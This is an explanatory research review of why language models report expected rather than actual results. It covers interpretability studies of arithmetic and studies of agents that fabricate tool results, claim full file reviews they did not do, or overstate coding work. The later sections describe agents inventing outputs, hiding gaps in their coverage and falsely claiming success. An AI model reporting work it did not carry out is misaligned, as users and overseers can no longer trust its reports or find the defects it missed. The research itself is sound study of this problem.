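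### A fixed amount of computation for each token

Language models process each token through a fixed number of layers, each building on the results of the one before. A model with 80 layers can therefore carry out only about 80 sequential rounds of calculation before it writes the first token of its answer. Some long calculations, such as sums, fit into fewer rounds, but most programs have to run step by step, and a long enough run will need more steps than the model has layers.

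Writing out the steps removes this limit. Once a model has written that `total` is 2, it can read the value from the text and use all its layers again for the next pass. To test whether the written values matter or extra tokens are enough, Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out each letter of the cipher without revealing it and to write an asterisk in its place. Accuracy fell to about the level of answering immediately, which was zero for most shifts, so GPT-4 needed the written letters.

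Limited computation explains why a model fails on a long run, but not why its wrong answer is so often the expected one. That must have another cause, such as the training text or the advantage of likely answers.

It also doesn't explain why written steps sometimes fail to help. Each step is also predicted text, and a model can predict it from the expected result. For the faulty average function, a model might write that total is 6, then 8, then 12, and that the answer is 4.0. These lines look like an execution trace, but they belong to a loop that starts at 0. More steps of this kind give the model more computation but no new information about the code.

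The experiment with changed programming languages shows both effects. Thimmaiah and colleagues also measured the share of variables whose final values a model predicted correctly, which is more lenient than requiring every value to be right. With one set of rules, a chain of thought raised this share for Qwen2.5 14B from 53% to 75% when the symbols were new, but the share went from 37% to 36% when familiar symbols had swapped meanings. If a lack of computation had caused most of the errors with swapped symbols, writing out the steps should have helped there too.

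A model's answer doesn't always follow from its reasoning, even when the reasoning is correct. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe asking Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its reasoning but began its answer with "No" before correcting itself. The researchers attribute the mistake to a strong tendency to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because such questions are often tricks.

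### Answering the question someone probably meant

A person who reads "bridge of their owl" will usually assume a typo and may helpfully correct it without comment. McCoy and colleagues note that models often correct typos even when asked to repeat a sentence exactly, and that this is useful in some situations. In Bayes' rule, P(input | output) is then the chance that someone who meant one thing would type another. If most people who write a function called average want an average, a model may answer as if the code computes one.

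Models sometimes fill in missing material in the same way. In an example from *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, a prompt introduces a blog post but includes only its title, followed by a question about what the post says on the history of the field. The model describes the missing contents anyway. The forum post suggests that training data contains many documents with missing text, for example because the text was in an image. One reader replied that they too would have taken the prompt as a request to invent the contents.

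Charitable reading should become less common when the instructions rule it out. But most models tested by Gu, Li and colleagues often gave the correct program's output even when told to follow the code as written. Telling DeepSeek-V3 to ignore comments helped mainly when it wrote a chain of thought. So charity may account for some of the errors, mainly when a model can apply the instruction as it writes out its reasoning.

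GPT-4's false explanation of the bracket checker is also hard to attribute to charity towards the programmer. A charitable reader could have pointed out that the programmer probably meant something else without claiming that the faulty line has no effect.

### Do models simulate processes or texts about them?

These explanations reflect a dispute about what a model learns from predicting text. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think of a language model as an author that can simulate many characters, including the assistant that users talk to. On this view, a model has to learn real procedures to predict text well. For example, it has to know how to multiply to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. They attribute odd mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", to limits of the underlying model, since an author who doesn't know a fact can't write a character who does.

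*‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs* questions how much calling a model a "simulator" adds to saying that it predicts the next token in its training data. It warns against reasoning as if a model simulated physics and then read off the text. One commenter doubts that anyone means this literally. Another defends the word because it counters the idea that models only repeat word patterns without understanding.

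The two views make different predictions only where texts about a process differ from the process. Most written multiplications are correct, so multiplying is the best way to predict them. The same is true of program output copied from a terminal. But when people describe from memory what a function returns, they often give what it was supposed to return, and a model that predicts such text well will repeat the mistake.

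The cipher experiments suggest that a model can both follow a procedure and favour familiar results in the same task. Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy generally fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, as one would expect if it moved each letter step by step and sometimes made mistakes. Accuracy rose again towards a shift of 25, because moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. GPT-4 also sometimes moved letters the right number of places in the wrong direction, which is another sign that it was following a procedure with errors. But the procedure does not explain why accuracy jumped at 13, the shift that takes the most steps and is by far the most common online, or why it was higher throughout for common words.

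### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that a different change would reduce the errors.

| Explanation | Experiment that would isolate it | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Train two copies of a model, one with added records of failed runs, and count expected-outcome errors in both | Meta's model learned from traces of correct and incorrect solutions, and *CWM* reports 94.3% on CRUXEval, which does not set expected and actual outcomes against each other |
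| Guessing pays | Train copies on different shares of faulty programs and check whether they start guessing at the predicted lengths | Only indirect evidence, such as GPT-4's gains on common words and losses on nonsense words |
| Limited computation | Keep the number of written steps the same but hide their values | Prabhakar and colleagues did this with asterisks |
| Charitable reading | Ask for the actual and the intended result of the same program | Gu, Li and colleagues asked only for the actual result |

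The advantage of guessing is hardest to separate from charitable reading, because both lead a model to favour what people usually mean. Asking for both the actual and the intended result could separate them. Suppose a model gives 4.0 when asked only what the faulty average function returns. If it then gives 2.0 as the actual result and 4.0 as the intended one, it was able to follow the loop and had probably answered the question it thought the person meant. If it gives 4.0 for both, charitable reading can't be the reason, because the question already distinguished the two results.

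## Models' accounts of their own calculations

When people ask a model how it reached an answer, it has to describe its own process. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model correctly answered 95. When asked how, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to make 9, but the steps the researchers found inside the model were different. This resembles an expected-outcome error, except that the mistake is in the steps rather than the result. The model described the method that schools teach, and a description of that method is also the most likely text to follow such a question.

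### Two paths to 95

Claude worked out the rough size of the sum and its last digit separately, at the same time.

| Path | Information about the two numbers | Information about the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | one is near 36, the other near 60 | it is near 92 |
| Last digit | one ends in 6, the other in 9 | it ends in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model could get the tens digit right without carrying. Its account was partly accurate, because it had memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, much as people do.

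To find these paths, the researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate part of Claude's calculations. This network has 30 million "features", each active only on certain inputs, so a person can often give a feature a meaning such as "the sum ends in 5". An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the answer. The graphs for the bare sum and for the conversation with the false account contained the same kinds of features.

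The graph describes an imitation of Claude and could be wrong about Claude itself, so the researchers also intervened on Claude directly. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit path failed but the rough-size path mostly survived, and Claude answered 98. The 9 in that answer still came from the rough size, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the other number's 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so the match with the graph is only approximate.

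The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts unrelated to arithmetic exercises, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

These experiments are good evidence that the two paths exist. The evidence that Claude did not also carry a 1 is weaker, because the graphs are incomplete. The imitation reproduced Claude's internal activity with an average error of about 22%, and it took as given which earlier tokens Claude drew information from. The researchers removed minor features from the graphs and grouped the rest by hand. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.

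### Carrying in other models

Textbook addition starts with the units and passes each carry to the next column. Models write numbers from left to right, one or more digits at a time, so they have to choose the first digits before writing the later digits, whose columns produce the carries.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in several open models. In one example, a model had to add 347 and 231, which makes 578. The researchers replaced the activity of its units group with the activity from 261 + 512, which makes 773. If the groups work independently, the answer should become 573. With 200 such pairs, Llama 3 8B changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for Llama 3 70B were 15% to 34%, so these groups can't be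 the whole mechanism.

None of those sums involved a carry. In a further test, Baeumel and colleagues took the units activity from 347 + 415, where the units add up to 12, and inserted it into 347 + 231. If the tens column received its carry from the units group, the answer should now be 582. Instead, the probability rose most for 572, the answer without the carry. Other parts of the model probably deal with carries, perhaps by working from the original digits.

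A model may represent a carry as a quantity that changes smoothly. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. According to them, the model estimates the full amount that flows into a column, with some error, and then rounds it down to get the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the amount that flows into the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. An estimate of 1.48 would still give the right carry, but if the true amount were 0.98, an estimate of 1.01 would turn a carry of 0 into a carry of 1. Qwen's mistakes did cluster near these whole-number thresholds, and its digits there were typically off by one.

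A model can represent something like a carry without following the textbook method. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that probes could read carries, sums and digits from the activity of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, at different depths in the network. But a probe only shows that the information is there, and the model may not use it the way a person would.

### Before the answer and after it

Claude gave its answer, 95, before it explained its method, so the explanation can't have contributed to the answer. Ordinary training doesn't check such an explanation against the calculation. The model learned to add because correct sums improved its predictions, and it learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it. Anthropic's researchers point out that these are different processes, so a model can have a skill it can't describe.

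If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before its answer, it could have used that line in the calculation. But a model can also make up a written step to fit an expected answer. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and claimed to have got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed no real calculation of the cosine, but it did show Claude dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. The true value is about 0.76, so Claude's figure alone would be weak evidence that it had worked backwards. But when the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's working consistently ended at the new one. When they replaced the cosine with an easy square root, Claude calculated the correct value whatever the user suggested.

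### Carries inside Olmo-3 and on the page

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared carries inside a model with carries in its written working. The study used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers have released checkpoints, or saved versions, from three stages of post-training. The first stage trained the model on example answers, the second on judgements about which of two answers is better, and the third on verifiable rewards, which depend on an automatic check of the answer. The models added two-, four- and six-digit numbers.

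Probes identified carries about equally well from the first and final checkpoints, but not very accurately. At the end of the prompt, they were right about the carry into a column 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written working, they did little better than always guessing that value.

Dalton then tried to change the carry. If a model wrongly carried a 1 into the tens column of 2,345 + 1,231 = 3,576, for example, it should answer 3,586. One method learned which part of the model's activity to swap between two sums with opposite carries. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time for the first checkpoint and 12.5% for the final one. Copying the activity directly from one sum to the other never produced it. Pushing the activity in the direction the probe had found had no more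 effect than pushing it in unrelated directions.

These failures show that reading a carry from a model's activity is not enough to conclude that the model adds by carrying. The model could still have an internal carry that is spread over more tokens and layers than the swaps covered, or that has a form the methods can't isolate.

The written working had a much clearer effect. On 77 problems, Dalton gave each checkpoint the working of all three and asked for the final answer. All three were more accurate with the final checkpoint's working. A separate test on 100 shorter problems used only the first and final checkpoints. The table shows how often each gave the correct answer.

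| Working supplied | Answer by first checkpoint | Answer by final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% |
| First two thirds of the first checkpoint's working | 19% | 20% |
| First two thirds of the final checkpoint's working | 22% | 17% |
| All of the first checkpoint's working | 89% | 91% |
| All of the final checkpoint's working | 96% | 95% |

Both checkpoints did best here with no working, so they evidently could add short sums without writing out the columns. The better working gave better results than the worse, but not as good as none. The models did very badly with unfinished working, perhaps because its partial results led them away from the full sum.

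The first checkpoint's working had led to 90 correct answers and the final checkpoint's to 97, close to the scores of the models that read it. Those models may have just adopted the answer that the working implied. In 10 cases, both checkpoints could solve the problem unaided but the supplied working ended in a wrong answer. The first checkpoint repeated the wrong answer in all 10 cases, and the final checkpoint in 7.

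Dalton also tested which part of the working mattered by blocking the model from using chosen passages. Blocking only the sentence that used a carry did little more damage than blocking a random one. But also blocking the sentence before it, where the model had usually calculated the carry, changed the final checkpoint's answers more often than blocking random pairs of sentences. The written carry therefore probably affected the answers, though blocking both sentences disturbed other digits too. A description of the textbook method is at least partly true of what Olmo-3 does when it writes out the columns before answering, but this study provides no evidence for that description when the model answers at once.

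### Does the working have to make sense?

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University doubts that the content of a chain of thought explains its benefit. To test this, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example gave a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm, before the path. The trace listed every square the algorithm considered, with the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. Because the format was strict, a program could check whether a model's trace was valid, a check that is nearly impossible for reasoning in ordinary language.

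Other models learned from the same kind of data, but with the traces swapped between mazes, so each trace was unrelated to its maze. They found correct paths about as often as the models trained on correct traces, and did better on types of maze absent from training. Models trained on correct traces were more accurate than models trained on paths alone, but they too sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct path. Further training that rewarded correct paths improved the paths but didn't make the traces more valid. The length of a trace also had little to do with the maze's difficulty.

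*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the traces mean. It adds that training usually rewards only the final answer, so there is little reason to expect it to make the steps more accurate. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compared the traces to words people mumble to jog their memory. The magazine also describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought.

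These results show that working can help a model even if its content is irrelevant, but not that models ignore relevant content. A model that has only seen traces from the wrong mazes has had to learn not to rely on them, whereas Olmo-3 had trained on working that belonged to the problem and often copied mistakes in the working. GPT-4 also needed the letters it wrote when it decoded ciphers, and asterisks did not work in their place. Whether the content matters may therefore depend on whether it was useful in training.

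A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half the steps barely lowered accuracy. Many other steps did affect the answers. Some of the steps with minimal effect may have contained useful information that was repeated elsewhere, like the carries in Olmo-3's working, where blocking one sentence did little because the sentence before it contained the same information.

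Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of this criticism. He told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that the failures Apple's researchers found came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. The critics did use small or open models in their experiments, and the researchers the magazine interviewed accept that such findings may not hold for the newest ones. But people outside the companies can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought. When OpenAI released the reasoning behind a mathematical proof in 2026, the text was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Because this summary was written after the answer, experiments on it couldn't show what the original steps had contributed.

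### Can models predict or describe themselves?

Claude's mistake raises the question of whether models have any reliable knowledge of their own processing. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) distinguishes predicting one's own behaviour from describing the mechanism behind it, and its benchmark tests only the first. In one task, a model had to name the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in the answer it would give to a prompt, without writing out the answer or any reasoning. Scores ranged from 38% for Hermes 4 405B to 60% for Llama 3.3 70B.

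Models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. In another task, GPT-5.2 predicted which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after a chain of thought. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were.

A model can do well on such tests even if it has no information about how it works. Whatever makes it likely to begin an answer with a certain word may also make it likely to name that word when asked. For example, when Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers with arbitrary words, it became better at predicting those words, although it had never been trained to predict them. Claude could likewise have predicted that it would answer 95 and still given a false account of the addition.

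Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to testing descriptions of mechanisms. They first trained models on tens of thousands of features, which are pieces of a model's internal activity, using descriptions from existing methods. They then gave the models a feature from Llama 3.1 8B and asked what kind of text produces it. For a feature that responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris, a good answer would be "city names".

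In the table, the first score measures how closely a description of a new feature matched the existing one. The second measures how well a description of the model's whole activity at one token predicted where similar activity would appear in a text. Both scores are out of 100.

| Model describing Llama 3.1 8B | Single features | Whole activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
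| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained (better version) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained (best of five attempts) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training made the largest difference for single features. For whole activity, which the models had not practised on, the choice of describing model mattered more. Even without training, Llama 3.1 8B described its own activity much better than its larger relative or Qwen did. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the same size, did as well as Llama 3.1 8B. The advantage may therefore come from having similar internal activity rather than any special view of oneself. The reference descriptions also come from a fallible method, so a high score for single features partly reflects agreement with that method.

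Li and colleagues also trained models to predict whether an answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were missing, and what the new answer would be. Anyone can check the prediction by removing that part and asking again. On this task too, a model generally predicted changes in its own answers better than other models did. But none of the tasks required models to describe the sequence of steps that led to an answer, which is what Claude got wrong about 36 + 59.

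## Agents that report steps they did not carry out

Claude's false account of adding 36 and 59 concerned steps inside the network, which researchers could reconstruct only in part. An agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, such as a file reader or a calendar. Its steps are easier to check because the software around it can record every use of a tool. Several studies from 2026 compared such records with what agents reported, and found many cases where agents reported steps they had skipped or results their steps hadn't produced.

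### How a model comes to write a tool's result

A language model can only write text, so an agent works in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a request for the weather in Mumbai. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, runs the action and adds the result to the text. The model reads the result and writes either another action or its final answer. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested three such agents on 12 routine tasks and noticed cases where an agent's claims didn't match its actions.

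The loop works only if the model stops writing after the action. A weather report is a likely continuation of a request for the weather, so a model that keeps writing may produce one itself, as in this made-up example.

```
Action: get_weather {"city": "Mumbai"}
Final Answer: It is 31°C and humid in Mumbai.
```

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied a harness that let a model report steps that were never carried out. The harness had no stop sequence, which is text that makes the model stop writing when it appears. It accepted any final answer it found and ended the run, even if the model had written an action just before the answer. In the weather example, this harness would never run the lookup, and the temperature would be a fabricated tool result.

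Gurram tested 13 models with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. A run counted as fabricated if the answer reported a tool's result or a completed action when no tool had returned anything. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Runs without a tool call | Fabricated results, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 of 200 | 0.0% |
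| GPT-4.1-nano | 2 of 200 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30 of 200 | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 120 of 200 | 14.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 81 of 200 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 190 of 200 | 38.5% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 126 of 200 | 42.5% |

These rates are probably too low, because the rule for detecting fabrication missed about a third of the cases that a language model judge flagged in the same answers.

The nine proprietary models produced 469 runs without a tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written an action and a final answer in one response, so the harness never ran the action. The harness doesn't fully explain the invented results, because models differed in how often they made one up. According to the language model judge, GPT-4.1-mini reported an invented result in 28 of its 30 runs without a call, compared with 29 of 120 for GPT-4o-mini. Runs didn't count as inventions if the model left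 the value blank, refused, or only said what it was going to do.

The interface also affected how often a model used its tools. Qwen2.5-14B made real calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with native function calling, where the model passes each call to the software in a separate, structured form. Gurram therefore treats the rates as properties of a model in a particular harness. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is much older, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. The simulated tools probably do not explain the rates, since in a small trial on other tasks, four OpenAI models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

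Some fabricated results are clear expected-outcome errors because the agent reports the specific outcome the user expected. For example, an agent asked to delete an event may report that the event is gone without deleting it. A made-up temperature fits the term less well, because the tool's reading can't be worked out from the request and an agent that skips the tool call can only produce a number of the expected kind.

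A model may also claim to have used a tool that it doesn't have. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce, a research non-profit, describe conversations with an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model couldn't run code, but it often claimed that it had, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. It also claimed to have tested a number and found it prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying mistake.

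### People accepted invented results too

Gurram checked the agents' answers with a program called a validator. Most of the simulated tools always give the same output for the same input, so the program can work out what they should have returned. It checks whether the agent made the necessary calls, whether the inputs were right, whether any change such as a new appointment really took place, and whether the values in the answer match the correct output. It uses no human or language model judgement. To test the simulated tools, Gurram repeated 10,396 recorded calls and got the recorded output every time.

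Three people also labelled 100 of the runs as correct or incorrect, and all three agreed on 91. But they had only a short description of each task to compare the answers with, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which doesn't contain the temperature.

The validator could score 85 of the same runs, and its verdict differed from the annotators' majority verdict on 18. When Gurram checked these 18 against the correct tool output, the output supported the validator in 16 and the annotators in none, and two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but had described a plausible result. In four others, the agent had correctly refused to book an occupied slot or to cancel an event that didn't exist. The annotators marked these refusals as wrong because the descriptions were written as if the action had succeeded, so the annotators too had relied on the expected outcome. One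 person made the final comparison, and Gurram had developed the validator while looking at parts of the same data, but the tool output leaves little room for opinion.

Automatic scoring that looks only at the answer can be much less accurate. On 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a program checked whether its answers shared words with the task descriptions, but only 5.6% with the validator. It used no tools in 94% of these runs. Its answers passed the word check because they mentioned the right city or event.

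Gurram also tested what happens when a tool does something other than what the model asked. The harness changed one detail of the model's first call, so that a request about London might return the weather in Manchester. When the changed call ran without an error, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the problem and repeat the call correctly. An agent normally has good reason to assume that the call it wrote is the one that ran, so this mistake is more excusable than inventing the weather. But the user still gets an account of the intended step instead of the actual one.

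### When a tool returns nothing usable

In most of Gurram's fabricated runs, the tool never ran. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied agents whose tool ran but returned nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 questions about made-up records, such as a bank account balance, and forced the model to call the right tool. Every call failed in one of eight ways. For example, the tool might report success but give the balance as "#Zx!!".

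An honest answer here is that the tool returned an unreadable value. Sethi and colleagues counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a balance without warning that the balance might be unreliable, or if it gave a false reason for not answering, such as a policy against discussing accounts. Most of the tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main results cover the 688 questions the tool was clearly meant to answer.

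The model gave dishonest answers in 10.17% of cases with a neutral prompt and in 14.10% when the prompt included an instruction to base its answer on the tool's result. The rate ranged from 12.06% to 24.67% with prompts from three widely available packages for building agents. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts of nine such packages and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

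The rate depended mostly on how the tool failed. The table gives the share of dishonest answers.

| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Prompt to rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Server error, marked as an error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Time-out, marked as an error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Response cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Response without the necessary field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
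| Outdated or unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 30.2% | 45.3% |

When the tool marked a failure as an error, the model almost always reported it. In the other six rows, the tool reported success, and the model had to infer from the content that something was wrong. Sethi and colleagues conclude that fabrication mostly comes from asking a model to notice a failure that isn't marked in its input.

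The highest fabrication rates need some caution because they also count answers that repeat unusable tool output, such as giving the balance as "#Zx!!" or "[REDACTED]". This is careless, but the model is repeating what the tool returned rather than giving the expected result, and few users would mistake it for a real balance. Cut-off and empty responses are a fairer comparison with the marked errors because they also contain no value to copy. For these, marking the failure reduced the rate by less, from between 3.5% and 8.1% to about zero.

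A short addition to the prompt cut the rate of dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. It told the model to begin with a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed, and to choose "failed" whenever the tool hadn't returned a usable value. Of the 688 answers, 92 improved and one got worse. Telling the model to verify the result without giving it a way to declare failure lowered the rate only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues think the first instruction works mainly because it names an alternative to answering. The model also has to report the status before it writes the answer, so the status line can influence what follows.

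The same added instruction reduced the rate less with the three packages' own prompts, for example from 12.06% to 5.81% for the smolagents package. The instruction also lists redacted placeholders, unreadable text and other failures that occur in the test, which may explain some of its success. Every tool in the test failed, so a model that always declared failure would have scored perfectly, and the results don't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good value.

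### Claiming to have read every file

Agents also misreport their work when all their tools function. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent has to review between 100 and 519 files and write a short report. One task is to check the security of a billing service, and another is to judge whether a collection of mathematical proofs is ready for publication. The prompts ask the agent to describe how it scoped its review. Eight of the 12 models tested ran in their makers' command-line software, and the four open models ran in Claude Code.

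A program checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had touched. It counted a file as touched if even one line unique to that file appeared in a tool's output, so an agent could get credit for a file it had left mostly unread. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's report with the list of files and sorted the incomplete reviews by whether the agent admitted the review was incomplete, didn't mention it, or claimed to have read everything.

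Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading: 52.8% explicitly claimed full coverage and 27.5% did not mention the untouched files.

| Model | Touched every file | Incomplete: claimed full coverage | Incomplete: left the gap out | Incomplete: admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
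| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
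| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Each model had 100 runs, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 40 because it refused the three tasks involving code. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but its reports usually didn't mention the gap, so counting only explicit claims would make it look more honest than it was.

False claims of full coverage hid real defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each collection of files, such as a billing service that stored full payment-card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The false claims themselves didn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because admissions were common in the proof task, where the defects were hardest to find. But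 a user who knows about a gap can check the remaining files.

In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are helper agents that take over part of the work. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading (93.8%, compared with 80.7% without subagents). The two groups of incomplete reviews may differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that delegation makes an agent's reports less honest.

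Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler collections of files, and refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general.

One of their smaller tests comes closest to the error in the `average` example. They gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. The step used a weaker condition than the standard argument needs. When the model approved the proof, its report gave the step with the standard condition, as one would expect the proof to read, and didn't mention the change. The report also said that the model had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, though the faulty step was the only one without a justification.

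### Reports on real coding work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 work reports from recorded sessions of developers' ordinary use of coding agents. They compared each claim with the earlier part of the session record and found that 37.24% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so the figure may not hold for company software.

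Yang, He and colleagues also studied 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted to after users challenged them. Only 13 misreported whether or when an action had taken place, or what it had changed. In 69.3% of the 339, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after real edits and passing tests. The sample excludes false claims that no user noticed, and an action that never took place may be harder to notice than a program that still crashes.

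Many of these claims describe what a change was meant to do. In one session, a program failed because its database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and reported that the tables would now exist before the program needed them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The routine discarded any piece of code that began with a comment, and all of them did, so it created no tables. As with the faulty average function, the agent had given the result that the routine's purpose suggested, but this agent could have run the code and checked.

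In another session, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service and told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. An agent in a third session reported that a website was healthy and running its latest fix, but the successful health check was for an older version. In each case, the agent had evidence for something close to its claim.

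Dealing with such a problem took the user an average of 4.3 further messages.

Developers have also documented the problem. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, describes a model that, during internal use, skipped checks that required almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

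According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, the model behind both is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it has completed a task. Digital Applied (2026) cites the June card for Fable 5, which puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6%, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs on OverclaimBench, so a low rate on one kind of report evidently doesn't carry over to another.

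### Why agents report work they did not do

One possible cause is that models continue a text the way such texts usually go. In ordinary text, a result follows a request, and a review ends with the statement that the reviewer has read the material. A model that continues this pattern should invent results mainly when the real ones are missing, and should stop inventing them when the text plainly states that a step failed. Gurram's 462 runs, the near-absence of false answers after marked errors, and the restated proof all fit this explanation. OverclaimBench is harder to explain this way, because the agent's context showed which files it had opened. But the context did not state that 40 files were still unread. The agent would have had to work that out by comparing two lists, much as Gemini had to infer that a tool had failed.

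Another possibility is that training rewards agents for seeming to finish. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing claim to have read 500 files gets the same reward as reading them and takes far less work. If so, false reports should tend to overstate what the agent achieved, and they should be most common on long or difficult tasks.

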